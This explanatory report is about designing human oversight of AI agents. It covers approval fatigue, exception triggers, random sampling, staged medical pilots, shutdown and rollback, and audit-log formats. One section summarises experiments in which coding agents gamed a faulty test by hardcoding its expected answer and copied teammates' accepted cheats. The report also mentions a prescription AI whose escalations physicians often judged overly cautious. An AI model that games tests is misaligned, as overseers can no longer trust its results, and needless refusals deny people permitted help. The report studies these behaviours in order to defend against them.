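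A more reliable agent can make this worse. Sterz and colleagues explain that it is reasonable for people to turn to other work when a system rarely fails, and that after a long period without trouble they may stop checking altogether, which psychologists call learned carelessness. If one in 200 of the distributor's exceptions were fraudulent, a clerk would see a fraudulent one about every four working days and might not recognise it.

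Developers describe something similar. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the point of being faster. Another said he would read nothing if he had three hours to deliver. Salerno and colleagues warn designers not to treat repeated approvals as a settled preference, since they may only reflect fatigue. If a system learned from approvals given out of fatigue, it would stop asking for permission.

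Developers who carefully review the code their agents write do not necessarily review the agents' actions as carefully. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among the others, 67% did, too small a difference to rule out chance. The equivalent at the distributor would be a clerk who checks the monthly accounts line by line but approves each payment at a glance.

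Knowing about the risks did not seem to help either. Of the developers who knew of security or privacy incidents or worrying practices involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who did not. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear of more incidents and approve more actions without close review. Developers of systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm also reported more approval without close review for six of the seven types of action. These self-reports from volunteers do not show that knowledge makes people careless, but they suggest that briefing developers on recent incidents won't be enough to ensure close review.

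### Where to put people's attention

In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users approve 93% of permission requests. By August, the company's figure was 97%. High approval rates do not prove that users are careless, since most commands are harmless. If one request in a hundred deserved refusal, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99%.

Claude Code can present a plan for approval before it starts work. Users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of single permission requests, so they evidently read some requests closely enough to disagree with them.

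One likely reason is that a plan gives approvers something to judge. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that plans and previews of file changes give approvers the most information, while the most common request, a raw single-line command, gives the least. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 31 of them, the approval request did not make the action's effects clear. For example, a request to run setup.py looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the file contains. In about 80 other reports, the agent acted without requesting approval, often because users had turned the requests off to avoid hundreds of them.

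Anthropic does not break the rejections down by reason, so the 39% figure does not show that people catch dangerous plans. A developer may reject a plan because she prefers a different design. A plan also describes only what the agent intends to do. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that 17 experienced developers used shortcuts such as taking test results as a guarantee that code was correct, and Mitchell and colleagues note that developers also treat a plan as a faithful guide to what the agent will do. Separate software therefore has to prevent the agent from departing from the approved plan.

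The distributor could apply this by having the clerk approve a weekly payment run of about 250 exceptions. Her screen would show each supplier's total beside its usual weekly total, with new suppliers and changed bank details at the top. She would open the invoices behind anything that looked odd, and the payment system would release only what was on the approved list. She would make fewer decisions, with more information for each. She could still miss a false invoice if the supplier's total looked normal, so she would also need to open some ordinary invoices at random.

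Anthropic recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems a business runs on. This is compatible with its experiment, because an engineer who reviews one serious change to a system she knows is better placed to spot a problem than a tester who meets a strange command after 50 routine ones. But the experiment did not test such reviews, so the advice is based on judgement.

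Default settings have meanwhile moved away from asking a person to approve each action. Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans on 14 August 2026, while large organisations still had to choose it. In October Anthropic announced that it would extend the default to most Claude apps on those plans. According to Anthropic's current documentation, Claude Code terminal sessions start in auto mode from version 2.1.283 onwards, regardless of plan. Administrators can enforce a different setting. If nobody did, a company whose policy in July required a person to approve every command could have stopped following it after a routine update.

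### Can a requirement for approval do harm?

A rule that requires human approval may reassure everyone else even if reviewers miss most dangerous actions. Green (2021) makes this argument about the public sector in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*. He examined 41 policy documents, including laws, official guidance and manuals, and found that they depend on people to oversee algorithms, which the evidence suggests people cannot do reliably. People accept bad advice and override good advice. Police in London judged facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Judges in several parts of the United States often overrode recommendations to release defendants, and were often harsher to Black defendants than to white ones with the same risk score.

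Green's second objection is that the requirement makes flawed systems look acceptable. An agency that would otherwise have to defend an unreliable algorithm can point to the person who checks it. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a risk score as long as it did not determine the sentence. Green argues that if the score cannot change any sentence, there is no reason to use it, and if it can, the judge's discretion does not correct its errors.

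He proposes that before using an algorithm, an agency should justify in writing why it suits the decision, provide evidence that the planned human oversight works, and then obtain public approval. A private distributor doesn't need public approval for how it handles invoices, but it could test its oversight by planting false invoices among the exceptions, with any actual payment blocked, and counting how many the clerks refuse. If they caught 12 out of 40, the finance director would know that approval stops roughly 30% of such invoices, and could lower the limits or change the screen.

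Sterz and colleagues take the criticism seriously but consider the research mixed. Operators catch errors in some settings, and psychologists know some of what helps them do so. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) extends their conditions to the reviewer's job. The job should feel meaningful, be possible to master and motivate the person to do it well, so approving 50 one-line summaries a day would not qualify.

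Mitchell and colleagues are less hopeful about current practice, arguing that long use of AI erodes the skills that oversight requires. For example, a clerk who no longer matches invoices herself becomes worse at spotting a bad match. They want developers to build in pauses at important points, and employers to rotate reviewers, train them to recognise fatigue and keep them in practice at the underlying work. They propose these measures in a position paper and do not test them on agents.

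Green anticipates part of this reply. He accepts that better design could improve oversight, but doubts that training can eliminate automation bias, and adds that even a perfect reviewer could not make an unjust system just. That last point matters more for an agent that rejects benefit claims than for one that pays suppliers. For the distributor, the dispute is largely about cost. It can meet Sterz and colleagues' conditions for 1,000 exceptions if it pays for the 33 hours and keeps them free of other work. The 60,000 tool calls are too many for this, and an approval button there would mostly produce a record of clicks. Legal duties of oversight, such as the one in the EU AI Act, do not change this.

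### Blame without control

When an approved action goes wrong, the approver is the easiest person to identify. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how responsibility can fall on a person who had only limited control over an automated system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the technology and the people who designed and bought it.

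One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. Without denying that the operators made mistakes, Elish points out that others had designed the control room and that managers had ignored weeks of trouble with the plant's clogged pipes.

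Green describes a similar case in Detroit, where police arrested a man because of an incorrect facial recognition match. The technology companies blamed the people who used the system. The police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, but admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The detective and his commanding officer faced discipline, although police leaders had chosen to use the system.

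Suppose the distributor's clerk approves a fraudulent payment of 7,000 euros late in the afternoon. It is her fiftieth exception of the day, and she bases her decision on a one-line summary. The log records her name and the time. Sterz and colleagues argue that a person is morally responsible only if she had the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge, and control over her own attention and actions. The clerk could have refused the payment, but she knew little about it, and her attention was probably failing. The people who designed her screen and set her workload had more control over the result than she did.

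The company can guard against this unfairness by making the head of accounts answerable for the conditions of review, and by recording what the clerk's screen showed and how many requests she had already handled that day. The same record could also count against the clerk, who is partly to blame if she had the documents and the time to read them but approved the payment without opening them.

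## Reviewing exceptions and samples

A trigger in the software sends exceptions to the clerk. The company has to decide in advance who receives each exception, how long that person has to respond, and what happens if nobody does. It also needs another way to find errors among the 9,000 payments that don't set off a trigger.

### From trigger to closure

The simplest triggers are rules, such as the 5,000-euro limit. Staff can predict exactly which cases a rule will pick out, but fraudsters can too.

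Other triggers are based on the agent's uncertainty. Gartner's *How Agentic AI Is Reshaping Manager Oversight*, written for heads of human resources, recommends that a person step in when an agent's confidence score falls below a set level. The score is useful only if it matches the agent's accuracy. If the agent reports 95% confidence on each of 1,000 invoices, about 950 of its answers should be right, and the company can find out whether they are only by checking a sample. Alternatively, the company can run the agent twice on each invoice and flag any disagreement, though both runs can make the same mistake.

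Anomaly triggers compare an invoice with past invoices, so they can catch problems that nobody wrote a rule for, such as a supplier who normally bills once a month and suddenly bills three times in a week. Most of their alarms are false. Suppose that 20 of the distributor's 10,000 invoices are fraudulent, and that the trigger catches 16 of them but also flags 3% of the honest ones. It then flags about 315 invoices, of which only about one in 20 is fraudulent.

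Suppose a 3,100-euro invoice, due in three days, bills for 60 boxes of packaging, but the delivery note shows 40. A rule on quantities triggers, and the payment system holds the money and sends the case to the clerk who handles packaging suppliers. It should go to her by name, because in a shared inbox everyone can assume that a colleague is dealing with it. Bolling (2026), in *When the machine should stop and call a human*, similarly distinguishes involving a person from merely notifying one.

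The clerk has until noon on Wednesday to answer. After that the case passes to her deputy, and a day later to the head of accounts. If nobody answers, the payment stays on hold, since a late fee costs less than a wrong payment. In other cases, waiting can cause harm. An agent that renews prescriptions could leave a patient without blood pressure tablets, so it would need a doctor on call. Some systems treat silence as consent and go ahead unless a person objects in time, which is reasonable only where the company can undo the consequences.

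Luo and Leon-Garcia build these pauses into an application and use them to get clarification or other information as well as permission. The clerk also needs to be able to give more than permission. She phones the warehouse, learns that a second van brought the other 20 boxes without a note, and approves the payment with a line explaining why. If split deliveries cause 60 exceptions a month, the head of accounts can then have the agent wait for the second delivery before it compares quantities. Clerks will report the triggers that waste their time. Whenever a bad payment comes to light, somebody also has to work out which trigger should have caught it.

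### How many reviewers the work needs

A clerk can approve a straightforward invoice in two minutes, but finding out what happened to 20 boxes takes longer. Suppose that 400 of the distributor's 1,000 exceptions, counting all kinds of trigger, need six minutes of investigation each. Those 400 are 4% of all invoices and take 40 hours a month. The other 600, at two minutes each, take 20 hours. Investigating all 10,000 invoices would take 1,000 hours, the work of more than six full-time employees.

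This saving depends on the rate staying at 4%. If a new model reads delivery notes less accurately and the rate triples to 12%, the investigations take 120 hours. A clerk who still has 40 hours closes 20 cases a day while 60 arrive. After a month of 20 working days, 800 invoices are waiting. Even if the rate then returns to 4%, the backlog does not shrink, because new cases use up all her time. With an extra hour a day, she would need 80 working days to clear it.

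But the backlog may never appear, because she can close all 1,200 cases in the same 40 hours by spending two minutes on each instead of six. The head of accounts should therefore watch the time per case and the share of refusals as well as the length of the queue.

A reviewer also needs spare time when exceptions arrive at their normal rate, because they do not arrive evenly. In the standard queueing model, which assumes that cases arrive at random and take varying times, the average wait is the average review time multiplied by *u*/(1 − *u*), where *u* is the share of her time spent on cases. At six minutes a case, the average wait is 24 minutes if she is busy 80% of the time and nearly two hours at 95%. Gartner advises employers to allocate time and authority for this work explicitly, and warns that exceptions can otherwise become a new source of burnout. The distributor could also decide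 beforehand that when 40 cases are waiting, a second trained clerk joins in and the agent stops handling whichever type of invoice is causing the surge.

Exception rates can be far above 4%. In January 2026, the state of Utah began a pilot with Doctronic, a health technology company whose AI system handles requests to renew prescriptions. TechTarget reports that the system escalated 28% of cases to a physician. According to a commentary quoted by Human Progress, physicians judged 69% of those escalations appropriate and 31% overly cautious. At a 28% exception rate, the distributor would need 280 hours a month for investigations, or more than 190 without the overly cautious escalations.

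### Errors that trigger nothing

No trigger fires when an agent is confident but wrong and the invoice looks ordinary. The forged 4,200-euro invoice described earlier, with a known supplier's name and a fraudster's bank account, could easily pass them all.

The Utah pilot gives some idea of how common such cases might be. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that over the first five months, physicians disagreed with 9% of the renewals the system recommended, none of which it had escalated. Disagreement does not prove an error. The commentary quoted by Human Progress states that at least one of two physicians agreed in 97% of cases, so the physicians sometimes disagreed with each other. The sample was small, and the physicians worked for Doctronic.

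Random samples can reveal errors the agent was confident about, because every payment has the same chance of review. The payment system should choose the sample, so that neither the agent nor the clerk can influence it. The clerk should match the documents before she sees the agent's answer.

If a share *p* of invoices is wrong, the chance that *n* independent reviews find no error is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% gives the 3/*n* rule mentioned earlier, *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With no errors in 500 reviews, the company can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 0.6%. Up to about 60 of 10,000 monthly invoices could still be wrong. One error in the sample would raise the upper limit to about 0.9%, and two to about 1.3%.

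The calculation holds only if reviewers notice every error in the sample. If they catch only 30%, as in the earlier example of planted invoices, and find no errors in a sample of 500, the upper limit on the error rate is 3/(0.3 × 500), or 2%, which is 200 bad invoices a month.

Samples are also a poor way to catch rare frauds. If three of a month's 10,000 invoices are fraudulent, a sample of 500 has only a 14% chance of including any of them, so the cumulative limits on each supplier remain necessary. A company that is more concerned about the amount of money involved than the number of invoices can make larger payments more likely to be selected, as auditors often do.

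At six minutes each, 500 reviews take 50 hours, more than the investigations do. The distributor therefore needs about 110 hours a month in total, and a plan that allows time only for the investigations covers little more than a third of that.

### Utah's staged pilot

In October 2026, Utah announced a pilot that moves in stages from approval to sampling. It lets an AI system from Nolla Health issue first prescriptions for acne to adults who have not visited a doctor. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that the system can choose only from preapproved treatments applied to the skin and does not handle severe acne. The pilot runs until 5 October 2027.

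| Stage | Patients | What physicians do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 100 | Approve each prescription before the patient receives it |
| 2 | Up to 500 | Review every prescription after the system has issued it |
| 3 | Later patients | Review a sample each week |

Accounts of the review schedule differ. ASCO AI in Oncology describes daily reviews in the second stage and weekly samples in the third. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), which quotes the company, describes reviews at least weekly in the second stage and a monthly sample of 10% in the third. Physicians would also review every case with an escalation or a side effect. To move to the next stage, Nolla needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. The first stage lasts at least four weeks and the second at least eight, so sampling could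 begin around the end of 2026 at the earliest.

The best feature of this design is that the company cannot loosen its own oversight without the state's approval. But the evidence at each stage is weaker than it looks. If no serious adverse event occurred among 500 patients, the true rate could still be as high as 0.6%, or one patient in 167. That is probably tolerable for a skin cream, but it would not be for a blood thinner. If physicians agreed with 95 of the first 100 prescriptions, the underlying agreement rate could be anywhere from about 89% to 98%. Nolla already reports agreement above 96%, so meeting the target would require no improvement. The company says two physicians independently approve each of the first 100 prescriptions, but both start from the system's proposal and may accept it too readily.

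Doctronic's pilot follows a similar plan but counts reviews separately for each class of drug. According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, physicians must verify the first 250 renewals in a class before the system can prescribe in that class on its own. After that, they check a random sample of about 10%. Counting by class prevents a good record on one kind of case from being used to justify less review of another, and the distributor could do the same for each type of invoice.

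The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires monthly reports that give physicians' agreement rates separately for accepted and denied requests. Companies can easily neglect the denials. At the distributor, an agent that wrongly holds invoices makes no bad payments but still annoys suppliers.

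Doctronic was still in its first stage after five months, with physicians reviewing every request. Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* reports that in April the state's medical licensing board strongly recommended suspending the pilot. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The draft agreement lets the Office or Doctronic end the pilot at any time, but it does not give the board that power. A company planning similar stages should decide who can move the agent back a stage, and include someone who does not benefit from its progress.

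### When agents copy one another

The 0.6% limit depends on independent reviews. If the payment system draws 500 invoices at random from the whole month, the limit holds for that month even if the errors are clustered. It fails if a clerk checks a convenient batch, such as every invoice from one afternoon, because these may all contain the same mistake or all be free of it. The limit also can't forecast next month's error rate if a mistake can spread between agents, since that rate may then be much higher.

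*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code could not pass. The instructions forbade code written only to satisfy the tests and told the agent to stop and explain if it could not complete the task properly. Some agents cheated anyway, for example by writing code that simply returned the answer the faulty test expected. In many experiments, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' work, usually marked as accepted or rejected.

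| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing from others; it worked alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had checked and nearly always rejected | 34% |
| Work by six neighbours in a network of 256, none of whom cheated | 2% |
| The same, with at least one neighbour who cheated | 44% |

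The fourth row matters most for exception review. The AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated, so rejecting bad work did not stop other agents from learning the method. In another experiment, a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance of the cheat reduced copying only from 96% to 68%. In the networks, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds, so a sample from the first of those rounds would have been a poor guide to the rate of cheating in the last.

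Some countermeasures worked better. When the record did not label the cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated if they had no warning from an honest agent, 12 cheated after one warning, and two cheated after two. Warnings were much less effective when the record showed the cheat as accepted, and 82% of agents still cheated after one warning. Handing the work to a new agent with only the first agent's notes also helped. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a new problem in the same conversation. Only 39% of the new agents did, close to the 32% among agents that had seen no cheat.

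These results all come from programming tasks, mostly with one OpenAI model, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. Claude Opus 5.5, the only Anthropic model he tested, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. In the networks, every agent followed the rule on a second problem. The experiments show that an agent's record when it works alone may not predict its behaviour in a group, but they do not show how often payment agents would copy one another's errors.

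Suppose the distributor runs ten copies of its agent, which share notes on how they resolved difficult invoices. One copy discovers that the system accepts any delivery note with the right order number, and the others adopt the shortcut. Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes tests the agents cannot see. The distributor would then keep a payment out of the shared notes until a person or a separate check had confirmed it. Removing refused cases from the notes also seems sensible, though Vaid did not test whether removal works. When a sample contains an error, the clerk should look for the same method in other invoices before she counts it as one error in 500.

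### Stopping the agent and undoing its work

If an error may be spreading, somebody has to stop the agent even if nobody fully understands the cause yet. An interruption pauses one task or one type of payment, while a shutdown stops every copy of the agent. Agents sometimes stop themselves, but the company must be able to stop them without relying on this. The payment system should reject the agent's requests, and the IT department should cancel its passwords. At about 56 payments an hour, averaging 1,200 euros each, every hour of delay adds about 67,000 euros of payments that staff must check.

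Stopping the agent suddenly can create new errors. If the bank has received a payment but the accounts do not yet show it, the agent may pay the same invoice again when it restarts. To prevent this, the company can give each invoice one permanent payment reference and set the payment system to reject a repeated reference. Staff also need a list of the tasks the agent had started but not finished.

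Managers will hesitate to order a shutdown if they have no other way to pay suppliers. Making the agent's payments by hand would take 15 hours of staff time every working day. A company that can't spare that time should agree beforehand which invoices to pay first and how long the rest can wait.

Rollback means returning a system to an earlier state. It is easiest for software, because the IT department can reinstall last month's model and instructions. Data is harder to roll back, because restoring Monday's supplier file also erases the correct changes that employees made on Tuesday. The department may instead have to reverse the agent's entries one by one, starting with the latest. Rollback cannot recover money that has already left the company's account. A rehearsal with test payments would show how long each step takes and whether the person on duty has the access to carry it out.

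### Keeping reviewers in practice

During a shutdown, the distributor needs people who can still match invoices by hand. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this difficulty in industrial plants. Automation leaves operators to take over when something unusual goes wrong, but removes the daily practice that would prepare them for it. She added that the first people to supervise an automated plant rely on skills from years of manual work, which later operators will not have. The distributor's present clerks matched invoices for years before the agent arrived, but a clerk who joins next year may see only the exceptions.

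Evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, where doctors use AI to spot growths in the bowel. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, summarises a study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) of 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland. In examinations without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before AI came into routine use and in 22.4% of 648 in the three months after. The fall of six percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5.

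The study was not randomised, and according to the review, a change in the mix of patients, a seasonal effect or a wider trend could explain some of the fall. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no significant loss among 13 doctors in Norway, based on 5,013 examinations before, during and after the use of AI. Experienced doctors found a growth of at least five millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before AI and 27.2% after. Less experienced doctors found one in 31.9% before, 39.5% with AI and 36.3% after, but the difference between before and after disappeared once the researchers adjusted for the patients and other factors.

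The two studies measured slightly different things, because the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients and the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once doctors stop using AI. Their study could have missed a modest effect, since some of the less experienced doctors performed few examinations in the last phase. They also counted growths by size, a less established measure than confirmed adenomas.

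Both groups of doctors kept performing colonoscopies throughout. The distributor's clerks stop matching ordinary invoices, so they could lose more skill than the doctors did, although no study here measures that. The monthly sample is an inexpensive way to guard against this loss. If the clerks match its 500 invoices from the original documents, they share 50 hours of ordinary practice a month, and new clerks can learn the work on the sample before they handle exceptions.

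## What a record of an agent's decision contains

A clerk who checks a sample of last month's payments uses the invoice, the order and the delivery note to see whether each payment was right. If a payment was wrong, somebody also has to find out how it happened, and for that they need the decision record, the linked set of log entries and documents from which a person can reconstruct one decision.

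### From an investigator's questions to fields

The contents of the record follow from what an investigator will ask.

| Question | What the record has to contain |
|---|---|
| Who authorised this? | The agent's identity, any user it acted for, the limit it relied on and the person who set that limit |
| What did the agent know? | The documents it received and the data it looked up, as they stood at the time; the versions of the model, instructions and tools |
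| What rule applied? | The version of each rule and the result of each check |
| What did it do? | Every tool call, with its time and its parameters, such as the amount and the account |
| Who could have stopped it? | Approvals, refusals and overrides; any alert, who received it and what their screen showed |
| What followed? | The reply from the bank or other outside system, and later complaints and corrections |

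Version numbers matter because an agent that pays invoices may have different instructions in June than it had in March, even if its name hasn't changed.

The record should also show expected checks that did not run. Software normally logs what happens, so a missing check goes unrecorded. CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a draft European standard on logging, defines an event broadly enough to include an expected change that does not occur. At the distributor, an example could be a bank account comparison that should have run before a payment but did not.

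It also matters when the software wrote each entry. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a log format in which every entry states whether the software wrote it before, during or after the action. If the software logged a check before making a payment, the entry is evidence that the check came first, which an entry written afterwards cannot establish.

Few companies will choose the right fields to record on the first attempt. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the draft international standard on AI system logging, acknowledges that developers cannot fully know what is important to log until a system is running. The distributor can expect to add a field each time an investigation fails because the record lacked it.

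### One disputed payment

Suppose that on 3 November the agent paid the forged 4,200-euro invoice described earlier, which showed a known supplier's name and a fraudster's bank account. On 1 December the real supplier's bookkeeper tells the distributor that her company never issued the invoice. A short record of the payment might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision number | P-110347 |
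| Agent and owner | Invoice agent, copy 3; head of accounts |
| Acting for | No individual user; scheduled morning run |
| Authority | Payment limit, version 7: known suppliers, under 5,000 euros; approved by the finance director on 1 September |
| Versions | Model 4.1, instructions 22, payment tool 9 |
| Received | Invoice 6618, by email at 08:51, for 4,200 euros, account ending 7731 |
| Looked up | 09:14:05, supplier 2086, revision 5 of the entry, account ending 0419; order and delivery note |
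| Checks | Amount: passed. Known supplier: passed. Supplier's 30-day total of 10,500 euros: passed. Account against supplier file: did not run |
| Tool call | 09:14:09, pay supplier 2086, invoice 6618, 4,200 euros, account ending 7731 |
| People | No approval required; no alert; clerk B on duty and able to stop the agent |
| Result | 09:14:11, bank accepted the payment and returned a reference |
| Afterwards | 1 December, supplier disputes the invoice; head of accounts opens a case |

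An investigator can learn from this record in a few minutes that the agent had the right account number but sent the money to the other account, and that no check compared the two. Clerk B could have stopped the agent but had no reason to. Much of the responsibility therefore lies with whoever let the payment tool accept an account number without checking it against the supplier file.

If the "looked up" entry were missing, nobody could establish what the agent had read in the supplier file. The investigator could open the file in December and find the account ending 0419, but somebody might have changed it to one ending 7731 before the payment and changed it back afterwards. In that case the distributor would have a dishonest employee or an intruder, and repairing the agent would not help.

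Suppose instead that the authority entry were missing and the finance director had cut the limit to 3,000 euros on 16 November. If the software stored only the current limit, the payment would look like a breach. The investigator could not tell who had authorised it, or whether anyone had.

Without the parameters of the tool call, the log would show only that the agent called the payment tool and that the call succeeded. The bank could still report where the money went, but not whether the agent supplied the account number or the payment tool took it from a faulty copy of the supplier file. The IT department would therefore not know whether to repair the agent or the payment tool.

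Even the complete record does not explain why the model disregarded the change of account.

### Links between agents and companies

The distributor's agent may send each invoice to another company's document-reading agent, which uses a model from a third company. With the bank, four companies are then involved, and each numbers its log entries differently.

The usual way to join such logs comes from software monitoring. The system that starts the work creates one ID for the whole case, and every later request carries it. Each step also gets its own ID and records the ID of the step that caused it. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for monitoring software, calls the whole case a trace and each step a span. The World Wide Web Consortium has standardised a way to pass these IDs with web requests.

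| Step in case P-110347 | Company | Step number | Caused by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handle invoice 6618 | Distributor | 1 | None |
| Read the invoice | Document company | 2 | 1 |
| Extract the account number | Model company | 3 | 2 |
| Make the payment | Distributor | 4 | 1 |
| Transfer 4,200 euros | Bank | 5 | 4 |

If the document company doesn't pass on the case number, the investigator also loses step 3, even if the model company kept a perfect log, since nobody can tell which entry is for that invoice. Timestamps are a poor substitute because the model company may handle many requests in the same second and the companies' clocks may disagree.

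Sharif's draft gives each agent its own session, a separate sequence of entries. When one agent delegates work to another, its log must refer to the other agent's session. But the draft's list of fields for a delegation omits that reference, so two companies could store it differently. The draft also doesn't define a field that links the second session back to the one that started it. An investigator who begins with an odd entry at the document company might never trace it back to the finance director's limit.

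The deployer, here the distributor, is the sensible choice to keep the chain of records complete, because it gave the agent its authority and has to answer to the supplier. It should create the case number, keep the main record, and require its vendors by contract to pass the number on, keep their entries for an agreed time and hand them over on request. Even if each of the four companies keeps its part of the record in 95% of cases, and the gaps are unrelated, the distributor will have a complete chain in only about 81% of cases.

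### Four formats and their status

A common format would save the distributor from negotiating all this with every vendor. Four formats are under discussion, but none provides a finished template for the record described above.

ISO/IEC 24970, the international standard, is the most general. A log entry can consist of a timestamp, a source, a code for the type of event, a severity level and the data itself. The organisation chooses which events to log according to risk and must justify the choice in its technical documentation. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), an overview by a German engineering association, describes the contents required in the 2025 draft, which concentrate on errors. They include the failed operation, any retries, escalation and recovery, with user identities where privacy permits. These records suit systems that fail visibly, but the forged invoice produced no error, so the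 distributor would have to add most of the useful fields itself.

Voting on that draft was due to close in February 2026. On 5 June, *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported that the standard had just reached the final draft stage. In July, *AI Act and Standardization* (Portail Qualité, 2026), a Luxembourg government data sheet, still listed it as under development. *Artificial intelligence* (DIN, 2026), an undated entry from the German standards body, gives the standard's title with the year 2026 but also lists it as a project. The final draft is therefore the latest stage with a reported date.

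The European draft, prEN 18229-1, relies on the international text for technical detail and, as Smith explains, fits it to the EU AI Act. For the purposes of the Act, CEN defines traceability as the ability to reconstruct from the logs how a system was functioning, in enough detail for an authority or the provider to verify that it matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. A log could meet that definition without showing who authorised the agent to pay up to 5,000 euros. The draft also defines harm in terms of health and fundamental rights, so a company's ordinary loss on a forged invoice probably falls outside that definition.

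The European draft has further to go than the international one. It entered enquiry, the stage for comments from national standards bodies, on 28 May 2026, and its planned publication date is 30 May 2027. A vendor that advertises conformity with prEN 18229-1 today is therefore following a text that may still change. CEN and CENELEC (2025), two of the European standards organisations, adopted exceptional measures in October 2025 to speed up this group of standards. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, following a published standard creates a presumption of compliance with the Act only after the Commission has reviewed the standard and the EU's Official Journal has published a reference to it.

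OpenTelemetry also has conventions for generative AI, which give common names to details such as the model, the agent, the tool and the amount of text processed. They are attractive mainly because many engineering teams already use the project's software. They are not a formal standard, and in 2025 the project still labelled them as in development, so the names could change. By default they leave out the model's input and output text, and they have no dedicated field for the manager who approved a limit. Engineering teams also often save money by keeping only a sample of traces, which is enough to find out why software is slow but will probably not include a particular payment that a supplier disputes.

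Sharif's format comes closest to a record of decisions. It has twelve compulsory fields, including the agent's identity and version, the type of action, the outcome and the time. None of them identifies a person or a limit. The fields for the model's identity, the policy that applied and any human override are optional.

In the draft's example, an agent transfers 500 pounds and produces six entries in 1.21 seconds, including a sanctions check and a decision to approve under "payment-policy-v3.2". The entries do not show who received the money, because the format stores the parameters only as a hash, a short code that is computed from the data and changes if the data changes. The entries also do not show who adopted the policy.

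Sharif's compliance tables also need checking. The draft describes ISO/IEC 24970 as a standard on life cycle processes and prEN 18229-1 as one on transparency, but both concern logging.

The draft has no official standing. It is an individual Internet-Draft, a proposal that one person submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. The current version, 01, is dated 19 August 2026 and expires on 19 February 2027 unless a new version replaces it. According to its header, it is intended for the standards track, but the IETF's status page for Sharif's first version showed no intended status and no publication stream.

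The distributor does not have to wait for any of these. It can use OpenTelemetry's numbering to link steps, turn off sampling for payments, and add its own fields for the limit, the person who approved it, the supplier entry and the checks. If it keeps those fields separate and clearly named, converting them to a later standard should be manageable.

### What it costs to keep records

Storage is the smallest expense. Sharif estimates that an entry with optional fields takes up to 2,000 bytes. With one entry for each of the agent's 60,000 monthly tool calls and one for each response, the distributor would need 240 megabytes a month, or just under 3 gigabytes a year. If invoice files average 300 kilobytes, storing 10,000 a month would add 36 gigabytes a year. The text that passes through the model could double that, but a laptop could still hold all of it.

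Logging also makes a system more complex and can slow it down, as ISO/IEC notes. The draft also requires designers to document how the system handles failures such as a full log. For a payment agent, the safest response is to stop, because otherwise it would keep making payments that nobody could trace.

Personal data is a harder problem. An invoice from a plumber who works alone may show his name, home address and bank account. Agents also read more than they need. If an email thread attached to an invoice mentioned that an employee was ill, the log would keep that too. Logs can also expose trade secrets, because a supplier's invoices reveal its prices, and the company that stores the distributor's logs may also work for the supplier's competitors.

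Sharif's draft forbids raw inputs and outputs in the log and stores hashes of them instead. An investigator can use a hash to confirm that a surviving document is the one the agent read, but can't use it to recover a deleted document. A log that contains only hashes therefore protects privacy partly by not showing what the agent knew. The draft lets companies that need the original data keep it, but only in a separate, restricted system linked to the log.

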